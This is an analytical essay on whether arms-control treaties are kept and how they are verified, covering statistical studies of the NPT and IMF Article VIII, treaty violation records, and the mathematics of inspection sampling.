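| ABM | One unfinished radar | Yes |
| INF | About 100 missiles | For about 20 years |
| CFE | No data or inspections from 2007 | Yes until 2007; nobody could check afterwards |
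| New START | No inspections from 2022 | Probably, perhaps with a small excess |

The table lists these treaties because somebody broke them, so it cannot be used to calculate a violation rate. A fairer group is the six treaties between Washington and Moscow that limited nuclear arms or missile defences and took effect: the interim agreement of 1972, ABM, INF, START I of 1991, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and New START. Not counting minor delays and disputes, Moscow seriously violated three of the six (50%). It clearly broke the central limit of only one, INF (17%). The 95% interval for the 17% figure is from under 1% to 64%, and even this is too narrow, because the same two governments appear in every case.

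The reply does not answer all of Dodge's argument. A small breach can prepare for a large one, as German training did before 1933. A limit may also hold because neither side wanted to exceed it. Her complaint about delay is well founded, since the United States made no public accusation until six years after the first 9M729 flight test. Her weakest claim is that authoritarian states cheat while democracies comply. She gives many examples of cheating but never counts the treaties Moscow kept, and she barely considers Moscow's complaints against the United States.

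### Lippert's study of European agreements

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, studied a wider group of cases, including treaties that few people remember because they worked. He scored 22 agreements between rivals on a scale from 0 to 1. Thirteen were fully successful, five were partly successful and four failed. INF, which Lippert counts as a limit on conventional arms, scored 0.6. The Washington, CFE and post-1918 peace treaties each scored 0.4, and the later London naval treaties and the Anglo-German agreement scored 0.

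Lippert based the score on how many years an agreement lasted, whether states still apply it, and whether and why the parties went to war. The score does not measure compliance. The 2008 ceasefire in Georgia gets the full score of 1 because it has held, even though Russia never pulled its troops back to their pre-war positions as promised. The peace settlements after the Second World War also score 1, for reasons that Lippert considers mostly unrelated to arms control.

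He then looked for combinations of four conditions that were linked to success or failure: a rivalry between great powers, nationwide limits on weapons, a demilitarized area, and an outside body to carry out the agreement. The combination most clearly linked to failure was great-power rivalry and nationwide limits, with no outside body and no demilitarized area. INF, CFE, the London treaties and the Anglo-German agreement all fit this pattern. By his scores, three of the nine agreements with nationwide limits fully succeeded, compared with ten of the 13 without them.

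The successes include modest arrangements such as the ban on fortifying Finland's Åland Islands, which dates from 1921 and still applies. A rival can leave one group of islands alone more easily than it can accept a permanent cap on its whole army. Outside bodies may help too. In a related comparison of 19 agreements, Lippert found that six of the nine with strong outside bodies succeeded, compared with two of the nine with weak ones or none. But many of the strong bodies were peacekeeping or monitoring missions in small territories, where success may have been easier anyway.

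The method cannot explain why the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine collapsed while those in Kosovo and Georgia lasted, because all three had the same four conditions. With 22 cases and four conditions, some patterns also rest on only two agreements.

Lippert himself is more hopeful than Dodge. In *European Conventional Arms Control* (Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, 2026), he counted some 40 such agreements since 1918, judged that they had succeeded more often than not, and recommended new ones with Russia. But a study he wrote with Jordan Becker found that only seven of 29 European agreements changed the existing balance of power or the positions of the armies. The rest mostly recorded what the parties already had, and such promises are easier to keep, which is a reason for caution about the success rate.

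## Does joining a treaty change what states do?

As far as anyone knows, about 96% of the NPT's non-nuclear members have never sought a nuclear weapon while bound by the treaty. Nobody can directly measure how much of this is due to the treaty, because that would require observing what the same states would have done outside it.

Comparing members with non-members can make a treaty look effective even when it has not changed any state's behaviour. Suppose that, in a world of 100 states, ten want a weapon and will try to build it whatever they sign. The other 90 join a treaty that bans it, and so do four of the ten. Four of the 94 members (4%) then pursue the weapon, compared with all six non-members. The whole gap is a selection effect, because the states that did not want the weapon were more likely to join.

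Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. Mostly sick people will take it, so comparing the two groups' health afterwards reveals little about the drug and could make a good one look harmful. Something similar may have happened with the NPT, because other governments put the most pressure to join on the states they suspect, and some of those already had weapons programmes when they joined.

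### Whether states mean to keep their word

Much of the modern argument starts from *On Compliance* (1993), in which Chayes and Chayes hold that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and they think no count of how often states comply could prove either this or the rival view that states break treaties whenever it suits them. They ask how one would score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan. The objection is fair for international law as a whole but weaker for a single treaty with a clear ban, where a researcher can at least list the members and the known violators.

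They give several reasons for expecting compliance. Officials do not have time to reconsider every obligation every year, so following a treaty becomes routine, and anyone who proposes breaking it has to win over the rest of the government. States help write the treaties they join and can refuse to sign, so the terms usually suit them reasonably well. Most governments also accept that law binds them and know that others will react to a breach. For example, a Soviet nationwide missile defence would have worried Washington even without the ABM Treaty, but building one in violation of the treaty would have damaged the whole relationship for years.

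Chayes and Chayes think that when states fall short, it is usually for reasons other than a decision to cheat, such as ambiguous treaty wording or a government's inability to do what it promised. They also think a treaty can work without perfect compliance, as long as compliance is high enough to satisfy the parties' main concerns. Imperfect compliance is easier to accept for late reports than for nuclear weapons, where even one violator may be unacceptable.

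Many lapses in arms control have come from ambiguous terms or limited capacity. The dispute over the American radars in Greenland and England arose from an ambiguous clause, and Russia and the United States missed their deadlines for destroying chemical weapons because the work was slow and expensive. But these causes don't explain most of the grave cases, which show signs of deliberate concealment. The Soviet Union disguised anthrax laboratories that broke the biological convention as a drug business, and Russia arranged its 9M729 flight tests too carefully for the breach to have been a mistake.

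Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but question how much the treaties required of the states that complied. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She hears few wrong notes at concerts there or in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

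Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it requires states to depart a long way from what they would otherwise have done. To show why deep agreements are hard to sustain, they use the example of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each would gain by cheating while the other complied, and as the promised cut gets larger, that temptation grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. To deter cheating, each side threatens to stop cooperating for a while if the other cheats. In their example, threatening to stop for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a tariff cut of 5%, but even threatening to stop for good cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

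The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the general result is hard to avoid. Shallow treaties need little enforcement, so if treaties were shallow, compliance would be high and punishments rare. Chayes and Chayes would expect the same pattern if governments were well-meaning, so compliance figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Early Soviet–American agreements support the sceptics, because keeping their limits mostly meant carrying out existing plans. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The SALT II agreement of 1979 required some cuts in launchers and bombers, but it would have allowed each side's total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70% by 1985.

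Later agreements went deeper. START I cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30% and warheads by about 40%, while the INF and CFE treaties required the destruction of thousands of weapons. Downs and colleagues hesitated to count these as deep because they would have compared the cuts with Soviet arms production, and the Soviet system was collapsing. Later events fit their theory fairly well. After Russia's government changed and relations worsened, Russia broke the INF Treaty and stopped carrying out the CFE Treaty. However, it kept to START I, and three treaties with one country are too few to test the theory well.

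They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty as evidence against the idea that violations are mostly misunderstandings. The treaty left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which helps explain the disputes over Japan's Pacific islands. But it set a clear limit on cruiser weight, and several navies deliberately exceeded it. They overstate the case by including the battleship *Yamato*, which broke no treaty.

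Their argument also has a weakness. Nobody can measure a treaty's depth without knowing what states would have done without it, so a sceptic can call any treaty shallow as soon as states comply with it. Testing the claim requires an independent estimate of how the members would have behaved if they had not joined.

### A test on currency rules

von Stein attempted such an estimate for a promise about money. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which commits them not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. A government that has accepted it should not, for example, stop an importer from buying dollars to pay a supplier. The subject suits a statistical test because many states have made the commitment and outsiders can see the restrictions, whereas weapons programmes are few and secret.

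An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than comparable non-signatories to impose restrictions. Von Stein reanalyzed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for non-signatories.

However, among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signature. Allowing for economic conditions, countries in those four years behaved just like countries that had already signed. Even long before signing, future signatories restricted payments less than countries that never signed. This is partly because IMF staff usually encourage a country to accept Article VIII only after it has removed most of its restrictions.

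Signatories differ from other countries partly in ways that no dataset records, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets. To allow for this, von Stein estimated three equations together, for whether a country signs, whether a signatory restricts payments and whether a non-signatory does. She found that countries that signed more readily than their circumstances predicted also restricted payments less than predicted, so an unmeasured trait is probably responsible for both. The correlation between the unexplained parts of the two behaviours was −0.53.

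She then calculated how the average non-signatory would have behaved if it had signed. Signing lowered its chance of imposing restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after it lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect that the standard method had attributed to signing, depending on the year.

Researchers say that a treaty "constrains" if it changes what members do, and "screens" if it separates states that would comply anyway from those that would not. Von Stein concluded that the IMF's Article VIII mostly screens. Screening is still useful, because banks and trading partners have some reason to trust a country that has made the effort to qualify.

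Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, pointing out that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. If joining takes political effort, mostly governments that intend to comply will join. Once they have joined, breaking the treaty would damage their reputation, which may keep them compliant when circumstances change. Simmons and Hopkins also thought that some of the improvement before signature might be an effect of the treaty, since a government may lift restrictions to be ready to join. Von Stein's answer was that countries backslid somewhat after signing, which is odd behaviour for a government that reformed to protect its reputation.

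The technical criticism weakened Von Stein's result more. Von Stein's model included a variable marking the years after signature. Because that variable perfectly predicts that a country has signed, the standard method has no valid solution. Simmons and Hopkins also reran the model with the hidden correlation set to zero and everything else unchanged. In the first year after a restriction, the estimated effect of signing rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between the old and new results therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

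They proposed matching instead. They took the six-year period around the date each of 66 countries signed, then searched 1,634 other such periods for the closest matches without a signature, based on past restrictions, wealth, trade and democracy. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than their matches.

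The 95% interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the true effect could be small or very large. Matching also adjusts only for measured traits, which is the problem von Stein set out to solve. Her method was probably too fragile to prove that Article VIII has little effect, but she was right that a simple comparison overstates that effect.

The result does not apply directly to arms control. The IMF usually waits until a country complies before urging it to join, whereas four states joined the NPT with active weapons programmes, so screening for the NPT is less strict. Cheating is also much harder to detect in arms control.

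### Matching NPT members with similar outsiders

The most careful attempt to measure the NPT's effect is Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's 2016 study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* The study uses the record of which states had joined about 280 treaties to estimate how willing each state was to accept treaty commitments in general.

Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* explains the logic behind such scores with three imaginary states. If all three join a weak treaty, an observer learns nothing about how they differ. If two also join a stricter treaty, and only one joins the strictest, the observer can rank them. Political scientists similarly rank members of a parliament from their votes. The direction of the scale is arbitrary, so readers need to know which end represents enthusiasm before they can interpret a plus or minus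 sign on treaty preferences in a later calculation.

Fuhrmann and Lupu then used these preferences and other characteristics to estimate how likely each state was to ratify the NPT in a given year. They paired years in which a state belonged to the treaty with years in which a similar state did not. This way, they compared a member that had been very likely to join with an outsider that had also been likely to join, rather than with a determined holdout such as India.

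Finally, they ran logit models on the matched data for 1970 to 2000. A logit model estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a state was pursuing nuclear weapons in a particular year. The coefficient on NPT ratification was −1.892. Raising the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.718) to that power converts it to an odds ratio:

*e*^(−1.892) ≈ 0.15

Other things being equal, the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were about 85% lower for treaty members than for non-members. The estimated annual probability was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

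These two percentages describe a simulated state with a high risk of wanting nuclear weapons. The figures for an average state would be much lower, since most countries have never come close to starting a programme.

The 6.65% for states outside the treaty and the 1.14% for members are the chances that a state is pursuing weapons in a given year, not that it starts a programme that year. A programme that lasted ten years therefore counts ten times. Treating the figures as yearly chances of starting, and compounding them over 30 years, would give a meaningless 87% chance of a programme outside the treaty and 29% inside it. NPT members actually began programmes at a rate of about 0.11 per 100 member-years, roughly a tenth of the 1.14%. The useful part of the result, if it is right, is the sixfold ratio between the two figures.

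### Reasons to doubt the sixfold difference

Earlier researchers had not found such a consistent effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 statistical studies that included the NPT. In six, the treaty was associated with less proliferation; in the other seven, the results were mixed or not significant. Most of these studies did less to account for selection, so they should not all get equal weight. But if the effect were as large and stable as the 2016 estimate implies, more of the earlier researchers would probably have found it, even with cruder methods.

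The political scientist Mark Bell re-examined the factors that researchers use to explain why states seek nuclear weapons. He found that the apparent importance of most of them depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the analysis. This matters for Fuhrmann and Lupu because they matched states on characteristics like these. If wealth, rivalries and the rest are poor predictors of which states want a bomb, two matched states can still have very different intentions.

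The disputed programme dates, such as those for South Korea and Iraq, are another weak point. Most of the programme years outside the treaty come from about half a dozen states, including India, Pakistan and South Africa. Changing the dates for two or three governments could therefore move the estimate a good deal, even though the data cover thousands of country-years.

In CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Daniel Bressler argues that even better data might not show how much the treaty restrains its members. Some governments have no interest in nuclear weapons and lose nothing by joining. Others want the bomb but join under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, then find that inspections and the threat of sanctions keep them from building one. In a third group, one government ratifies the treaty and a later one with greater nuclear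 ambitions regrets it but fears the alarm that leaving would cause. The treaty restrains only the second and third groups, but all three appear in the data as members without a bomb, and all have good reason to claim that they never wanted one.

A researcher could separate the NPT's effect from states' existing interest in nuclear weapons if states had joined at random, or if some accident had pushed certain states to join without otherwise affecting that interest. Nobody has found a convincing accident of that kind. Bressler therefore suggests that the NPT's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke use for a question that the available data cannot answer, however many observations there are.

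Fuhrmann and Lupu anticipated part of this objection. They calculated how strong an influence missing from their data would have to be to explain away their result, and got figures of 3.4 and 6.7. A higher figure means that more hidden bias would be needed, and CSIS reads the analysis as showing that the bias would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. But the test doesn't measure how much bias there is. A leader's private wish for a bomb is about as strong an influence as one could imagine, and governments work hard to hide it from anyone collecting data.

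If selection accounted for as much of the remaining gap here as von Stein attributed to it under Article VIII, the treaty would lower the simulated state's 6.65% to between 2.8% and 6.4%, instead of to 1.14%. The treaty could therefore be anything from worth having to almost useless. However, there is no particular reason to expect selection to account for the same share with nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann and Lupu had already removed some of it.

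Judging by the case histories, the NPT probably lowers the risk of proliferation among states tempted by the bomb. South Korea, for example, gave up its plutonium plant under pressure that would have been harder to organise against a state with no treaty obligations. But the sixfold figure is better treated as an optimistic estimate than as a central one.

### When one state's restraint depends on another's

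Matching treats each state's decision as separate, as a drug trial treats each patient. In Kaplow's account, by contrast, each state will comply only if it sees some minimum level of compliance by others. That minimum may be very low for a state with no enemies, while a state with a dangerous neighbour may need almost everyone, or at least that neighbour, to comply.

When a treaty is new, governments can judge how well states are likely to comply only from its design, above all its inspections. Later they can also use its track record. If a newly discovered violation lowers a state's estimate of compliance below the minimum it requires to keep complying itself, that state may start to cheat too, which gives the next state a reason to do the same. Repeated evidence of compliance can have the opposite effect. Kaplow expects the record to matter more when inspections are strong enough to make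 it informative.

Governments have often tied their own nuclear choices to what other states do. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked them on what conditions they would give up the right to nuclear weapons, and most of the 62 that replied wanted their neighbours to give it up as well. Secret Japanese commissions studied the nuclear option into the early 1970s, and Japanese officials warned the Americans that further nuclear tests by India or others could push Japan towards a bomb. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976, after deciding that it was safer under American nuclear protection. When it reconsidered the nuclear option in 1994 and 1995, it counted possible damage to the treaty among the drawbacks of acquiring nuclear weapons.

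The 1990s seem to fit the theory. Fifty-one countries joined the treaty during the decade, including South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. When Kaplow wrote in 2013, it was the only decade of the nuclear age in which no state had begun a weapons programme. But the Cold War had just ended, which removed some states' reasons for wanting a bomb and made others readier to join. Its end may therefore explain the decade's good record as much as the treaty does.

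Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, finds that states were more willing to sign a treaty when it looked effective, judging by its membership, verification, enforcement and history of cooperation. This suggests that strictness can attract members, because a government giving up a weapon wants to know that its neighbours have done so too. The usual view is that stricter treaties attract fewer members.

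If he is right, comparing members with outsiders may understate what the treaty does. Japan was not bound by the NPT in 1975, but it had less reason to build a bomb if the treaty was already restraining other countries. A matching study would count Japan that year as an outsider that stayed non-nuclear without the treaty's help. The more a treaty reassures members and non-members alike, the smaller the difference in their behaviour, and the less we can infer from that difference about how many programmes the treaty prevented.

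### A bargain between Washington and Moscow

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the NPT as collusion between the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union both preferred a world with few nuclear states, but each might have been tempted to let a useful ally acquire nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, each restrained its own side on the understanding that the other would do the same. Smaller states joined and complied largely because the superpowers had agreed to make them.

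Some of the history supports this view. Kaplow notes that both superpowers worked to get their client states to sign in the treaty's early years. American pressure, more than inspections, ended the South Korean and Taiwanese efforts. Yet the superpowers did not hold back Israel, India or Pakistan, and Kaplow adds that American pressure poorly explains when countries joined.

Superpower pressure could also bias a matching study. A state that depended on Washington for its defence was for that reason both more likely to ratify the NPT and less able to run a weapons programme. Unless the data capture that pressure, the study will count its effect as an effect of ratification. The treaty may still have helped by giving the two superpowers a common rule to enforce and a way for each to see whether the other was enforcing it.

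If Coe and Vaynman are right, the NPT's past record may be a poor guide to its future, because that record comes mostly from decades when Washington and Moscow, though hostile to each other, both wanted other countries to stay non-nuclear. In September 2026, Russia and China voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council, which suggests that this shared interest may have weakened.

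## How verification works and what it costs

If states keep a treaty only while enough others do, as Kaplow argues, they need a way to know what the others are doing. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is complying and then assessing that evidence. Some treaties provide for no verification, but the most extensive systems work in roughly the same way.

### From a declaration to a finding

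Each party begins with a baseline declaration, in which it lists what it has and where. An NPT member tells the IAEA about its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and updated the list twice a year.

Inspectors then count what is there and compare it with the list. Every missile under New START carried its own serial number, which inspectors could use to look up where it belonged. To check warheads, inspectors picked a missile at a base, had the host's crew remove its nose cone, and counted the covered objects underneath.

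Nuclear material is harder to count because much of it is powder, liquid or gas. Inspectors keep accounts instead:

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock = material unaccounted for

The difference between a plant's recorded plutonium and the measured amount should be zero, but no measurement is exact. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1%, has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so enough plutonium for about ten bombs could go missing without exceeding the measurement error.

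Cameras and seals help inspectors detect what happens between their visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. The IAEA's traditional metal seals have unique scratches inside, which technicians photograph before use and check against the photographs when the seals come back. Cameras take pictures at intervals shorter than the time a crew would need to move nuclear fuel.

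Inspectors return on routine visits to recount some items, change the seals and review the pictures. They aim to check separated plutonium about once a month and low-enriched uranium, which is much further from being usable in a bomb, about once a year. The IAEA carries out around 3,000 such activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

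Governments also watch each other with national technical means, such as satellites. Some treaties make this easier by banning interference with satellites or requiring a party to leave things in view. Under START I, the United States cut up old B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open for about three months so that Soviet, and later Russian, satellites could see them. Bans on concealment matter to American officials in particular because the U.S. Code requires them, when judging whether a treaty is verifiable, to assume that the other side will use any concealment the treaty does not expressly forbid.

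A party or the inspectorate can ask to visit a suspect site. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection, though none ever has. The IAEA can demand a similar visit, called a special inspection. It did so in North Korea in 1993, but North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT.

The last step in verification is to judge the evidence. Each year, the IAEA concludes for most states only that the nuclear material they declared stayed in peaceful use. For about 75, it draws the much stronger conclusion that all their nuclear material did.

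### What a random check can find

Inspectors rarely have time to examine every declared item, so they check a random sample. Suppose a state has declared *N* items, *d* of them violate the treaty, and inspectors check *n*. The chance that they pick at least one violation is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 100 items, five violations and 20 checks, the inspectors miss everything only if all five violations are among the 80 items they leave alone. The chance of that is

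(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.32

so they find at least one violation about 68% of the time. A second, independent sample the next year would raise the figure to 90% if the violations were still there.

To have a 95% chance of finding a violation in a single visit, the inspectors would have to check 45 of the 100 items, or 95 if there were only one violation. Verifying a treaty therefore costs much more when a single hidden item matters than when only a large excess does. These figures also assume that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only 80% of them, the 68% chance falls to about 59%.

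A larger arsenal is not necessarily harder to check. If 5% of items are in violation, 20 random checks find at least one violation about 65% of the time in an arsenal of 1,000 items, nearly as often as in an arsenal of 100.

If the state keeps its five violations in a building it never declared, none of the items on the list is a violation, so *d* is zero. The two C terms are then equal, their ratio is one, and the chance of detection is 1 − 1 = 0, even if inspectors check all 100 declared items. As inspectors get better at checking declared sites, a state that wants to cheat has more reason to do it elsewhere.

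### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. Sampling, seals and accounts mostly test correctness. Iraq's declaration to the IAEA before 1991 was largely correct but far from complete.

Inspectors can find an undeclared site only if somebody first suspects it and they then get inside before the evidence is gone. For example, using invented numbers, if the chance of suspicion is 30% and the chance that a visit then succeeds is 50%, the overall chance is 15%. Because the two chances multiply, inspectors need both information and access.

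The IAEA's members responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the agency's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare its uranium mines, fuel research, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment and the use of every building on a nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. A secret enrichment plant needs parts, ore and trained people, so the wider declaration gives analysts more chances to notice inconsistencies.

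The protocol also widens physical access. Inspectors can usually visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building at a site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that detect microscopic particles of enriched uranium or plutonium. They can also ask to take samples at places the state never declared. But the agency needs a reason for each visit, and the state can shield commercial and military secrets.

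About 140 states have the IAEA's Additional Protocol in force, but it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. The IAEA can reach its stronger conclusion, that it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work, only for states that have accepted the protocol, and even that conclusion doesn't prove that no such work exists.

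### Why states refuse inspections

Governments worry less about the expense of verification than about inspectors seeing secrets unrelated to the treaty, which is their main fear. The IAEA's regular budget for safeguards is around €150 million a year, about the price of two modern fighter aircraft.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general theory that arms-control agreements are unusual because inspections good enough to expose cheating may also expose the inspected state's targets and weaknesses. Without that risk, two rivals should often be better off agreeing to arm less, since arming is expensive and enough inspection would reveal any cheating.

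They work this out in a model in which one state might arm secretly and the other watches. Leaving out a small adjustment for time, the first state will comply if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects a round that fails. *S* is the value the two sides save by having a deal, *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

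This example uses invented values of 10 for *S*, 60 for *G* and 1 for *k*. If each round of secret arming has a 10% chance of success, monitoring has to detect at least 44% of failed rounds. If the chance is 15%, it has to detect at least 76%. A state that can build the weapon quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

That is the minimum level of access. Above some maximum, the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If the maximum in this example corresponded to 60% detection, the slower state could accept an agreement with a detection rate between 44% and 60%. The faster state could not accept any agreement, because it would have to reveal more than was safe. This problem doesn't arise when a government can already see enough with its own satellites and spies, because the agreement then exposes nothing new.

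Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. Inspectors had good reason to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and that office guarded him. The CIA had also placed people on the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had given up its weapons, and American officials took this as evidence that it still had them.

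Between the world wars, British officials could accept limits on battleships because spies and newspapers would notice a new one being built. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and the Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

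In the INF Treaty negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring at one missile plant in each country. About 30 Americans lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk for 13 years. They checked departing missiles with a sensor that could detect a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

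These cases make it hard to doubt that the fear is real, but it is less certain how many agreements it has prevented. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much spending better inspection arrangements would have avoided. Soviet leaders decided that inspections were safe at about the time they decided that they wanted better relations with Washington, so either change could explain the INF Treaty. The United States wanted Saddam gone for several reasons, so even a perfect inspection might not have saved him.

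The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, but real inspectors sometimes do. If 1% of checks on a fully compliant state wrongly suggest a violation, 20 checks have an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Closer inspection can therefore create disputes as well as settle them.

Better monitoring technology may help or hinder agreements. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* explains that satellites that see more from outside a country make agreements easier because they need no one's permission. Equipment inside the country helps only if its owners can show exactly what it records. One solution is an information barrier, which measures a warhead inside a closed box and shows only a green or red light. The inspected state has to trust that the device stores nothing else, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has rigged the light. Artificial intelligence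 makes it harder for the inspected state to trust the device, because software may extract secrets from data that looked harmless when both sides agreed to share it.

### How many agreements provide for inspection

Tefera and colleagues sorted the 128 agreements in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database by type of oversight, which gives some idea of how much access states have accepted. Nearly 40% have no oversight. The rest provide for consultation, self-reporting by the parties, or checks on compliance. This analysis and several others came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, so the figures warrant some caution.

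Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted 99 checking mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. A mechanism is one kind of check, such as a right to visit missile bases. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found the same 99 mechanisms in 31 agreements. Neither team explains the difference, but on either count only about a quarter of the 128 agreements provide for checking.

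| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An international body | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

Treaties with many members have a practical reason to leave inspections to an international body. Two governments can arrange to visit each other, but 190 members would form nearly 18,000 pairs. International bodies also use cameras and other remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as parties that inspect each other. They run nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, although the right to request one may go unused.

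The CFE Treaty, which had 30 parties, bans both concealment and interference with national technical means, and the nuclear test ban treaty also forbids interference. These provisions contradict Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who report that all ten clauses against interference and all seven bans on concealment are in bilateral agreements.

Tefera and colleagues also describe a rise and fall in new agreements with independent checking, counting 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. They use "independent" loosely, because the Americans and Russians inspected each other under several of these agreements. The count for the 2000s is also doubtful, since a 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its five members to accept IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol.

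The broad decline holds, at least for new agreements between rivals. But counting new agreements misses the growth of inspection under old ones. Most of the states that accepted the Additional Protocol brought it into force after 2000, and the database classes this as strengthening the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, not as a new agreement.

Miars and colleagues score verification from 0 to 100. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access count most, followed by whether inspections happen automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. The table lists their scores alongside what happened later.

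| Agreement | Score | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 | Both sides kept the limits |
| New START | 56.8 | Russia refused inspections from 2022 |
| INF | 53.7 | Russia deployed about 100 banned missiles, by American estimates |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 | The United States left in 2018; Iran then exceeded the limits |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 | The United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
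| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | Secret Soviet and South African programmes |
| Antarctic Treaty (no military bases) | 17.4 | No known serious violation |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.8 | No known violation |

The two lowest-scoring treaties have the best compliance records, probably because hardly any states wanted to put weapons in the places they cover. Rivals demand strict inspection when they expect cheating to be tempting, so a simple comparison of treaties could make inspection look harmful.

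The Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties inspect any station on the continent at any time, yet it falls at the low end of the scores, below the biological convention, which has no inspectors. The score counts mechanisms, so it can undervalue a single very broad right.

Sánchez García and colleagues found no significant link between the number of checks in an agreement and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. If anything, that share was slightly lower for agreements with more checks. This fits Kaplow's view that states value strictness, but it doesn't refute Coe and Vaynman, because the database contains only agreements that governments concluded and leaves out negotiations that failed over inspections.

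The burden also falls unevenly. The NPT, for example, exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from the inspections it requires of other members. *Who watches the watchers*, a forum post on another team's coding of the 128 agreements, reports that inspectors' powers and members' duties tend to grow together, while members' rights to contest a finding lag behind.

### What Washington and Moscow can still see

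The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START before Russia suspended it in 2023, according to *Fears grow of new nuclear arms race as key U.S.-Russia treaty expires*. The treaty's expiry in February 2026 removed the legal basis for resuming either, so each country now relies mostly on what it can observe on its own.

Satellites can reveal quite a lot about large objects. Deep Cuts' *After New START*, a fact sheet by American, Russian and German specialists, judged that satellites could probably still check the treaty's limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers. But an American submarine missile can carry up to eight warheads, and a satellite can't see under the nose cone to count them. Either side could therefore add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles with much less chance of detection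 than if it built new missiles.

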